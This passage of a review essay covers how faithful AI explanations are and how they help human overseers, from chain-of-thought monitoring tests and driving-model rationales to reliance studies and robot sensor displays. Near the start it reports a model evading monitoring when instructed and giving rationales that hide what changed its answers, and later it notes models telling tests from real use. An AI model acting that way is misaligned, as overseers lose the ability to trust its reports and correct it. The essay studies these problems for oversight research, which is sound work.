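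Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needs. Some were empty or nearly empty. When the evaluators compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in all. In a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, and an overseer who read only the chain of thought would have missed some of those acknowledgements.

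OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they compare two models rather than estimate how often Astra gives a false reason in ordinary use. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers instructed it to, although OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. The company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Rationales from driving models

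A vision-language-action model for driving takes in camera images, writes a rationale such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and outputs a path for the car. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between functional reasoning, which improves the driving, and faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the path. In a comparison of 200 scenes, further training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

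The researchers' strict test of faithfulness overwrites one step of a driving model's reasoning. If the text said to keep the lane and someone changes it to a right turn, the car's path should turn right. Training on this test directly is impractical, so they built a critic called Pinocchio that checks whether the scene, the justification, the decision and the path fit together. They prove that a faithful model would pass all such checks if the critic made no mistakes. Passing does not prove that a model is faithful, because it can write a consistent rationale while computing the path without using the text.

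Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the path moved. Since a model might react to any change in wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path).

The table gives two of these effects as a share of the movement seen when the researchers blanked the cameras. It also shows how often an unedited path ended on the side, left or right, given in the rationale.

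| Model and test set | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Paths ending on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's paths usually matched its stated direction, but changing what the text said altered the paths less than deleting the text did. The text and paths probably agree largely because both come from the same images and instructions. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the content of its text, but its stated direction predicted which side the path ended on no better than chance. That is a crude measure, since a car that swerves round an obstacle and returns to its lane ends up with little sideways displacement.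 Still, an overseer who only compared the text with the paths would trust AutoVLA's rationales because the two match, a reason the editing test doesn't support.

A weak response to edited text does not prove that a rationale is false, because the text could name the right causes without playing any part in steering. To test whether it names the right causes, researchers have to change the scene rather than the text.

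Manalu and colleagues tested three of the models by erasing the object that a rationale cited from every camera view and letting the model produce a new rationale and a new path. If both change, they may depend on the same part of the scene. If only the rationale changes, the object probably affected the text but not the driving, unless something else in the scene would have produced the same path. The new rationales consistently left out the erased object, but the paths did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original rationale proposed moving right to avoid a stopped truck. With the edited images, its rationale proposed moving left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

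*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead takes its training rationales from a rule-based planner, which outputs a path along with a trace of the constraints and safety checks behind it. Software turns the trace into text, and the driving model learns from the text and the path together. These rationales are faithful to the planner if the conversion is accurate. The driving model might still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so it would need the same tests as any other model.

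### When the outcome is enough

Some researchers reply that people often don't need to know the reasons. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that understanding a system's internal workings should not be the decisive condition for using it. Hospitals authorise surgeons without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI: permission for a specific use, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and conditions for revoking permission. They would refuse permission to a system that lacks any one of these, however well it does on the others.

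The argument is convincing when someone can check the result itself. A proof checker can confirm a proof regardless of how a model found it. If the employee only wants to know whether the robot was right to stop, touching the glass is enough.

It is a less convincing guide to what happens next. A robot that stopped because of its battery might drive into the same door tomorrow on a full charge. Enough trials with different doors and battery levels would expose the problem without anyone asking for a reason, but those trials would be a counterfactual test. Someone also has to keep checking after release. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found a prospective study of performance after release for only 62.

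In other cases, people are also entitled to check the reason. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. Suppose a lender's model rejects someone because of their postcode, but the letter cites their low income. The income may be low, but the applicant could spend a year raising it and still be refused. Konrad and colleagues accept the need for reasons and appeals here, but they don't think these require a full account of how the model works.

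Checks on outcomes also become less reliable if a system can tell when someone is testing it. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and people scored 0.92. A system with a deceptive objective could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Konrad and colleagues concede that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect this, but they argue that it should not be the only basis for deciding on deployment, because detecting a problem does not guarantee that anyone can fix it.

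## When an explanation helps a person decide whether to rely on the system

The employee supervising the delivery robot can't rerun it with the door open every time it stops. They have to use the message and whatever else is on the screen to decide whether to leave the robot where it is or send it on. Researchers have often tested whether explanations improve decisions like this one, with mostly disappointing results. People who receive an explanation often do no better than people who receive only the system's answer, and they sometimes accept more of its mistakes.

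### Verifying the answer

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) proposed a reason for this. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the system's answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

Their thesis concerns a person who receives a model's recommendation on a single case and makes the final decision. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person 60%. An explanation that persuades the person to agree every time raises the person's accuracy to 90%, which is no better than the model alone.

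A path drawn through a maze meets the standard. Finding the way out can take a long search, but anyone who has the path can check it just by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, which probably take very long to solve in the worst case, although a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

A list of feature weights doesn't let a person check whether the model's answer is right. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and lists age and earlier arrests as the facts that counted most. A judge may agree that these facts matter, but can't work out from the list whether this defendant will reoffend, even if the list is a perfectly faithful account of the model.

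Highlighting part of a text can help a reader verify a model's answer in one task but not in another. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the enthusiastic phrases, those phrases don't confirm the classification, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

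Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experiments from 25 papers:

| Could people verify the answer? | Complementary performance? | Experiments | Typical explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Feature importance for predicting income or reoffending; highlighted regions of images |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 | Highlighted text for sentiment; written arguments for logic questions; similar images |
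| Yes | Yes | 5 | Paths through mazes; written rationales for answers to questions |

The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The table is therefore consistent with the thesis but doesn't test it. To test it, researchers would have to make the same answer easier or harder to check and see whether people's decisions change.

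Faithfulness also has a smaller role in the thesis than in the counterfactual tests. If a model found the exit by a shortcut and drew the path afterwards, the path would misdescribe how the model found the exit, but a person could still use it to check the answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness.

A person might still use a faithful explanation to catch a model relying on a bad reason, but Fok and Weld doubt that this often helps. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review. If it is right for a bad reason, the person may reject a correct answer, and at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

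### Grading reliance

Researchers often say that explanations should produce "appropriate reliance", but they use the phrase in two ways. Under outcome-graded reliance, a person should accept the model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Under strategy-graded reliance, a person should accept the model's answer when they can expect the model to do better than they would.

Fok and Weld prefer the second definition. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the model predicts that both will repay. The first repays and the second defaults. Under outcome grading, relying on the model was right for the first applicant and wrong for the second, although no lender could have told them apart.

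Outcome grading can also hide large differences in performance. In another of their examples, a model sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell exactly when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%. Both accept the model's correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so their expected accuracies are

Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

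Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, though Blake gets nearly half the images wrong.

Strategy grading suits an overseer who can't check the answer. If colleagues have checked 100 of the robot's reports of glass doors in person and found 95 correct, the employee has good reason to believe the next report, and that decision remains reasonable even if the report turns out to be false. But a policy based only on past performance can't achieve complementary performance, because it defers to the same party every time.

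### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answer. They expected people to weigh that effort against the ease of agreeing with the answer. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

Across five experiments, 731 online participants solved mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a path to the suggested exit, and that path ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which would be 25% if they were guessing.

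The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points.

| Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path instead of no explanation | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawn path instead of no explanation | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
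| Drawn path instead of no explanation | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The drawn path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, and the interval for those mazes is consistent with one, but the data don't establish it.

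The written directions are the most informative comparison because they gave the same information as the drawn path, but as a list of steps ("left, up, right") that participants had to trace on the maze themselves. In an exploratory analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference between written directions and no explanation at all. They also let 76 participants trade pay for help. On average, participants gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for written directions.

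In a small follow-up, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and average overreliance among the 15 people who saw this version was zero. This shows that people will reject an answer once they know it is wrong. But software has to detect the mistake before it can colour the illegal part of a path, so a real system could withhold the suggestion instead.

These were low-stakes puzzles with flawless explanations, and Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to medicine or law. The participants could also see the whole maze. If the AI alone had seen the walls, they could not have told a path that went through a wall from one that didn't, and the employee has the same problem with the glass door.

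### Heat maps on chest X-rays

The best-known medical experiment is a 2023 study in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital clinicians, reported that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

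Two of the cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy, six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The explanation was a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on.

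Some of the models were deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73% baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
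| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious errors and ignore the predictions, but the heat maps seemed to have no effect on overreliance. The result fits the verifiability thesis, because a highlighted bone can suggest that the model has a bad reason but can't show whether the patient has pneumonia. Jabbour also raised the possibility that some clinicians didn't know how to read the maps. The study was a web survey, so its results may not hold in a hospital ward, and the models are now several years old.

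*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result for brain scans. In the experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the regions that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

When a study reports that explanations help, readers should check which cases it used. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct, so an explanation would have improved clinicians' accuracy even if it merely made them more willing to agree.

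### Written explanations from language models

Language models can write fluent explanations in place of heat maps, but recent trials suggest that fluency doesn't solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a person earned more than a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers used in March 2025, supplied predictions that were right about 67% to 76% of the time.

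One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as persuasion increased. Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The model is old, and a newer one would probably predict better, so following it would lead to fewer mistakes. But better-written explanations would still not let participants see the student's grade, because the explanations drew on the same table of facts that participants already had.

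In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to decide whether to use each of an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could click to open the two evidence documents behind each verdict. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw only how certain the system was.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Those given a written explanation used the documents less, but relied on the documents when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the documents.

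People can find something useful without making better decisions because of it. The setup also made checking unusually easy. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. Still, the preference makes sense, because opening a document lets the overseer observe information that only the system had before.

### The value of an explanation

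Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it can improve a decision. Their method requires the possible states of the world, the available actions, a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the joint probability of each state and each signal the person might receive.

Next comes an ideal decision-maker who knows all these probabilities and always picks the best action. With information *V*, this agent's expected score is

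*R*(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ] ].

Let *X* be everything the person can see about the case, *H* the decisions people make without the explanation, and ∅ no information about the case. The method then defines three quantities:

- The **theoretic value** is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), the most that anyone could gain by using the information about the case.
- The **human-complementary value** is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*), the part of that information which people's own decisions do not already capture.
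- The **behavioural value** is the average score people achieve with the explanation minus their average score without it.

The first two are ceilings that researchers can estimate before showing anyone an explanation. The third takes an experiment.

Suppose the robot has stopped, and the employee must keep it there if a person is in the way and otherwise send it on. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A person is there 40% of the time. The camera picture shows a person in 90% of these cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the others. The robot's message just reports what its camera shows. This gives the following probabilities:

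| Camera picture | Robot's message | Person there | Nobody there | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | "My camera shows a person" | 0.36 | 0.06 | Keep it stopped |
| Empty corridor | "My camera shows nobody" | 0.04 | 0.54 | Send it on |

With no information, the best policy is to always send the robot on, which scores 0.60. With the picture, the ideal agent scores 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90, so the theoretic value is 0.30. Adding the message leaves the score at 0.90. Each picture comes with only one message, so the rows, probabilities and best actions stay the same.

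Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove in general that if software computes an explanation from inputs and a prediction that the person already has, the explanation can't improve an ideal agent's score. It can help only people who don't make full use of what they see.

Most people don't. Suppose the employee is watching several screens and overlooks half of the pictures that show a person. Their score is 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.54 = 0.75, where the 0.03 comes from overlooked pictures that seemed to show a person when no one was there. An ideal agent who saw only the employee's decisions could do no better than follow them, so the human-complementary value is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. If the message reduces the share of overlooked pictures from half to a fifth, the employee's score rises to 0.288 + 0.012 + 0.54 = 0.84. The behavioural value is then 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09, which is 60% of the possible gain.

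The proof doesn't apply when the system has privileged information. If a glass door replaces the person and the other numbers stay the same, the camera picture looks the same whether or not the door is there, so the ideal agent scores 0.60 with the picture alone. Adding a message that reports an ultrasonic reading that is right 90% of the time raises the score to 0.90. A message from a robot that always reports a door would add nothing, and the employee can't tell from the camera picture which kind of robot they have.

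Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7 points. Since random words can't help anyone verify an answer, highlighting them may have made people more willing to trust the model, an effect Fok and Weld report from other studies.

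In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained little information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Researchers could have calculated this in advance from a pilot study in which people saw no explanations.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to help. A warning that a model is unreliable could lead people to make better use of their own knowledge, even though a summary of the model's overall accuracy doesn't give the answer to any particular case. This is a fair objection to the claim as a general rule, but part of the disagreement comes from different standards for what counts as help. If an explanation raises a person's accuracy from 55% to 65% while the model alone scores 85%, the explanation has behavioural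 value but has not produced complementary performance.

### Debugging, learning and contesting a decision

Fok and Weld limit their thesis to explanations that help someone decide a single case. They think explanations may be better suited to finding faults in a model, auditing it or learning from it. For example, a clinician can't tell from the heat map on the bones whether the patient has pneumonia, but an engineer who sees the same error on many X-rays has good grounds to retrain the model. Faithfulness matters here too, because a map that misrepresented the model would lead the engineer to look for the wrong fault.

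Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat debugging and auditing as decisions their method can also score. In one test, an auditor had to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanation listed up to five features of the model's internal activity. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but even with five, the auditor's accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. The auditor was a language model standing in for a person, so the result is weak evidence of how human auditors would perform.

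Learning is harder to measure, because an explanation that doesn't help someone with the current case might still improve their later decisions. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each case whether they had been right, but 20 cases give people little chance to learn a model's weaknesses. A fairer test would run for longer and then remove the explanations to see whether participants had learned from them.

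Someone who contests a decision may be able to verify things that the decision-maker can't. If a lender says it refused an applicant because their recorded income was too low, the applicant can check that figure against their payslips, even though nobody can verify that the applicant would have defaulted. The applicant also has a right to a reason, which a measure based on decision scores leaves out. None of these uses helps the employee who has to decide now whether the robot should move.

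## Showing the overseer what the sensors recorded

The employee needs the ultrasonic reading to judge the robot's message. The company could supply it in several forms, each of which lets the employee check something different. It could stream the numbers as they arrive (a raw feed), draw them on the camera picture (an overlay), play the stop back afterwards (a replay) or have software describe the readings in words (a narration).

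| Form | What the employee sees | What they can check | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feed | A plot of distances that drops to 1.2 metres | Whether the reading changed before the robot stopped | That the sensor works and nothing altered its readings |
| Overlay | A mark on the camera picture, 1.2 metres ahead | Whether the echo comes from apparently open floor | The same, and that the mark is in the right place |
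| Replay | The stop again, with the readings and commands from that moment | The order of events, and what the robot took each object to be | That the log is complete and the playback accurate |
| Narration | "Something 1.2 metres ahead returned an echo" | Whether the words fit the camera picture | The readings, the wording and the choice of what to mention |

### Readings and interpretations

If an ultrasonic echo returns after a time *t* and *v* is the speed of sound, the distance is

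*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

At 343 metres per second, an echo that returns after 7 milliseconds comes from 1.2 metres away. This calculation assumes a certain air temperature, because sound travels more slowly in cold air. At freezing point, the same echo would come from 1.16 metres. The difference hardly matters in a corridor, but larger errors can arise later, when the robot's software places the distance on a map, compares it with the building plan and attaches the label "closed glass door".

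A box labelled "door" on the employee's screen shows the robot's interpretation of its sensor readings. The box and the robot's message come from the same inference, so the employee learns nothing from their agreement. A mark labelled "echo, 1.2 metres" would show the reading without the interpretation.

People don't necessarily expect a robot to mention its sensors. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of a household robot and asked what explanations they would expect for its actions. Some answers only stated a fact, such as "The fridge was empty". Others indicated how the robot knew, such as by seeing creases in some fabric or by its sensors being triggered by darkness. Both kinds may sound natural, but an overseer can work out which sensor reading to ask for only from the second.

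### Overlays

*SENSAR* (Cleaver, Muhammad and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that draws a robot's data over the real scene using augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to the view through a phone, tablet or headset. The device locates the robot by recognising a printed image, then draws the data around it. In the demonstration, a small wheeled robot carried a laser scanner and a depth camera.

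Red markers show where the laser scanner has measured a surface, and yellow markers show the robot's planned path. A coloured grid shows the estimated probability that each patch of floor is occupied. A yellow human figure appears where the software detects a person.

A person in the room can compare all this with what they see and notice what the robot has missed. In one run, red markers covered a nearby wall and the robot drove past it safely. In another, the scanner malfunctioned and the wall had no markers. The planner chose a shorter route through the wall, and the robot hit it. The missing markers showed that the fault was in the sensing rather than the steering. Without the overlay, a person would have seen only a robot turning into a wall, much like the bystanders who filmed the crash in Chicago.

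This was a technical demonstration without a user study, so it doesn't establish how often people would notice missing markers in time. They can only notice a missing marker if they see the obstacle themselves. If the corridor robot's ultrasonic sensor failed, the remote employee would see an open corridor with no markers, just as they would if the corridor were clear.

The layers in SENSAR involve different amounts of interpretation. The red markers are close to the scanner's measurements, although the software thins out the data before drawing it. A missing marker could also mean that the software removed a point or that the connection dropped. The human figure depends on an algorithm that searches the laser data for the outline of a pair of legs. If it mistook two chair legs for a person, someone looking at the real scene could spot the error, but a map showing only the figure would give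 no sign of it.

Cleaver and colleagues also adapted the system to an educational robot and drew the robot's ultrasonic reading as a blue cone extending towards the detected object. A cone suits the sensor better than a dot, which would imply a direction that the sensor hadn't measured. At 1.2 metres, a 30-degree cone is about 64 centimetres wide.

A projector can put similar graphics on the floor, so nobody has to hold a device. But the robot then needs extra hardware and a flat surface, and anyone who steps into the beam blocks the picture.

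Timing also affects how people interpret an overlay. *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible* reports that people lost the impression that a robot's perception had caused its action if the action came more than 600 milliseconds later, or if it came first. A slow overlay could therefore make a correct explanation look wrong, and a fast one could make a wrong explanation look correct. For example, if the battery protection cut the motors just as the cone reached the door, the employee would probably conclude that the door had caused the stop. Showing the motor controller's status beside the cone would make this mistake less likely.

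### Replays

An overlay helps only while someone is watching, and the objects involved in an action may be gone by the time an overseer asks about it. In *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay*, Han, Williams and Yanco (2022) addressed this by having a robot repeat its earlier movements while a projector displayed what the robot had perceived.

Their robot had to collect parts for a gearbox. Its vision software mistook a torn-up wood chip for the bottom of a gearbox, and the robot picked it up. The robot could not have explained this error in words because its software had not detected it. During the replay, the arm moved as before, and the projector marked the grasped object in green and two real gearbox bottoms, which the robot had recognised correctly, in white. A person who saw the green mark on the wood chip could tell what had gone wrong.

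The system works in four steps:

1. Developers divide the task into separate actions, such as picking up a part or driving to a table.
2. They choose which actions to record, and add code that starts recording before each one and stops it afterwards.
3. While the robot works, a database stores its movement commands, the data behind the projections and any speech, all with time stamps.
4. For a replay, software sends the stored messages out again on a common clock, so the movements, pictures and sounds return in their original order.

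The second step limits what an overseer can investigate. If the robot fails during an action that nobody chose to record, the overseer cannot replay it. Inaccurate playback can also mislead people. Han and colleagues found that when the robot repeated a drive, its final position was a few centimetres off. If it then repeated placing a part, the gripper might hover over the wrong compartment, and an observer could mistake this for the original error.

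A replay also can't show what the robot would have done without the wood chip, because the robot follows its stored commands and will reach for the same spot even if the chip is gone. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun the vision and planning software on the saved camera images with the chip edited out.

Zhao Han and Holly Yanco tested the replays in *Communicating Missing Causal Information to Explain a Robot's Past Behavior*, and Han and colleagues summarise the experiment. The 665 participants saw or heard different combinations of repeated movement, projection and speech. They had to work out where the robot had grasped the wrong object, why it had taken a detour, and which wrong compartment it had put a part in.

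Combining projection, speech and repeated movement worked best overall, but the most useful single form depended on the question. With projection alone, 60% of participants could infer the reason for the detour. Speech alone let people identify the compartment quickly. When the question was about the grasped object, projection or speech helped more people answer quickly, but more people also reported that they couldn't find the answer. With repeated movement, people took longer and answered accurately. The results for trust and workload were inconclusive.

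### Raw data and narration

A replay takes time to watch, and a raw feed requires someone to interpret it. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to put a robot's readings into words. Their system, RONAR, selects moments when the camera picture or the robot's joints have changed a lot, or when the robot moves to the next step of its plan. It then summarises the surroundings, the robot's state and the plan separately, and combines the summaries into a narration.

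They asked 24 people to diagnose failures of a household robot that was supposed to put a cup in a sink. Each person saw four failures, one on each of four interfaces:

- the robot's video;
- the video with plots of readings from its joints and base;
- the video with selected frames and the current step of the plan;
- the same display as the third, with a narration.

Each of the 24 participants saw a different pairing of failures and interfaces. They had to say when the robot failed and then explain why. Three robotics experts judged the explanations.

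Adding the plots to the video didn't make people more accurate. Narration made diagnosis faster. Wang and colleagues also report that people were most accurate with the narrated interface, but elsewhere they describe accuracy as similar to that with plain video, so the evidence that narration improves speed is clearer than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

In one example, the robot's extended arm had hit a chair, but the picture didn't show this, and most participants thought the robot had failed to find the sink. The narration included the arm's slight extension and a warning that something might obstruct the robot. A joint reading would also have shown that the arm was extended, but a viewer would have had to find it among the other plots and realise why it mattered.

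The system's more detailed summaries mix measurements with interpretation. One gives the arm's extension as 19.23% of its maximum, then adds "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much". An overseer can check the percentage against a log. The added sentence is easier to understand, but someone has already decided what counts as "mostly retracted" and whether that is retracted enough to clear a chair.

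A narration can also leave out the important moment. Test runs averaged 1,018 frames, of which RONAR kept about 30 at the setting the researchers chose. For 38% of the failures, none of the kept frames fell within 1.5 seconds of the failure. Keeping only the frames where the robot began a new step of its plan would have reduced the average to 12 and still captured 57% of the failures, compared with RONAR's 62%. Most of the successful selections therefore seem to have come from changes in the plan, not from changes in the picture or the joints.

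An overseer who reads a fluent narration can't tell from the text that a frame is missing. Newer language models would probably write better narrations than GPT-4o, the model in this study, but they couldn't describe a moment that the selection step had removed. Linking each sentence to its video frame and sensor readings would help, especially if the overseer could also view the moments between the selected frames.

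None of the interfaces included a deliberately false narration. The study therefore suggests that reasonably accurate narration helps people find failures, but it does not show whether they would notice if the narration were wrong.

### What people need to know when a robot fails

Robots can also convey what they have perceived through gestures, but people can easily misread these. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) analysed answers from 372 people who watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup. Nobody told the participants that the cup was slightly out of reach.

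The video had six versions. The robot either did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half the versions it also shook its head. The researchers meant the gestures to suggest that the cup was out of reach, but participants took the head shake as a refusal to obey and found the purpose of the arm movement unclear. They wanted an explanation in all six versions. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, by Han, Yanco and Phillips, describes the experiment with a slightly smaller sample of 366.

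When asked why the robot should explain itself, 98 participants said the failure didn't meet their expectations. Another 82 wanted to confirm that the robot could do the task, would do it or would do it correctly. Forty-three wanted to fix the robot or get help for it, and 21 wanted to correct their own behaviour. For these last two groups, an explanation has to indicate what someone could change. "The cup is five centimetres beyond my reach" would do that, and a person standing nearby could measure the distance.

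In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which information helps people diagnose a fault. They simulated a robot that moved objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons. They recruited 80 people and excluded 10 who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help, leaving 70.

Participants first diagnosed six failures without an explanation. For the next twelve, the explanation depended on their group. One group still received none. Another learned only which action had failed, for instance that the robot could not find an object. Other groups also learned the cause, the last successful action, or both. The group given both learned, for example, that the robot had finished scanning but could not find the object because it was hidden from view.

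People diagnosed failures better when the explanation included the cause than when they got no explanation or were told only which action had failed. The fullest explanation had the clearest advantage over no explanation, both for failures visible in the scene and for internal faults that were not.

The researchers knew the true cause when they wrote these explanations, so every explanation was correct. When the fault was internal, participants could score well by repeating the explanation, even though nothing in the pictures could confirm it. The study shows that people understand and use correct explanations, but not that they can recognise false ones.

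In a second study, Das and colleagues trained a model on simulated kitchens to generate the explanations from the robot's state. Its explanations for failures in a simulated office were correct 82% of the time on average. It sometimes gave the object's position as the cause of a failure when the actual cause was a controller error. A person who believed this would move the object, and the robot would presumably fail again, which would at least show that the explanation was wrong.

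In an experiment with 41 participants, the researchers gave one group the best of ten trained models. They found no significant difference between its explanations and those written by hand. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), a real robot worked with 55 people, one at a time, to put household objects on a shelf. After a failure, the robot asked for help and gave a short explanation (the failed action), a medium one (that action and why it failed) or a long one (which also mentioned the last successful action).

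When the robot couldn't pick up an object, everyone who received a short or long explanation in the first round solved the problem. When it couldn't reach the right place on the shelf, only 18% of people with the short explanation put the object where it belonged, compared with 61% of those with the long one. Some people may have put the object on the upper shelf because they didn't realise that the robot couldn't reach the lower one.

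More detail did not always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, the success rates were 82% with the short explanation, 55% with the medium one and 97% with the long one. The short and medium groups had only 11 people each, so these percentages are rough. Longer explanations also came with more detailed requests for help. For the shelf problem, the short request was "Place it for me", while the long one specified the part of the shelf that was out of reach. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions rather than from knowing the cause.

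### Keeping the data independent of the robot

In all these systems, the readings pass through the robot's own software before they reach a person. If that software can change the readings, they add no protection against a false message, as the redundancy bound implies. SENSAR is a partial exception because the view of the room comes from the person's own device, although the markers still come from the robot.

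A separate sensor gives the overseer information that doesn't pass through the robot. In the corridor, the company could put a magnetic switch on the glass door, with its own battery and a direct link to the employee's screen. The switch would show whether the door was closed even if the robot's software had failed completely. But it would work only for that door, so someone would have to install and maintain one at every door the robot might come to.

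If the company uses the robot's own sensor, it can protect the readings after the robot has saved them. A write-once log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. One way to make changes detectable is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

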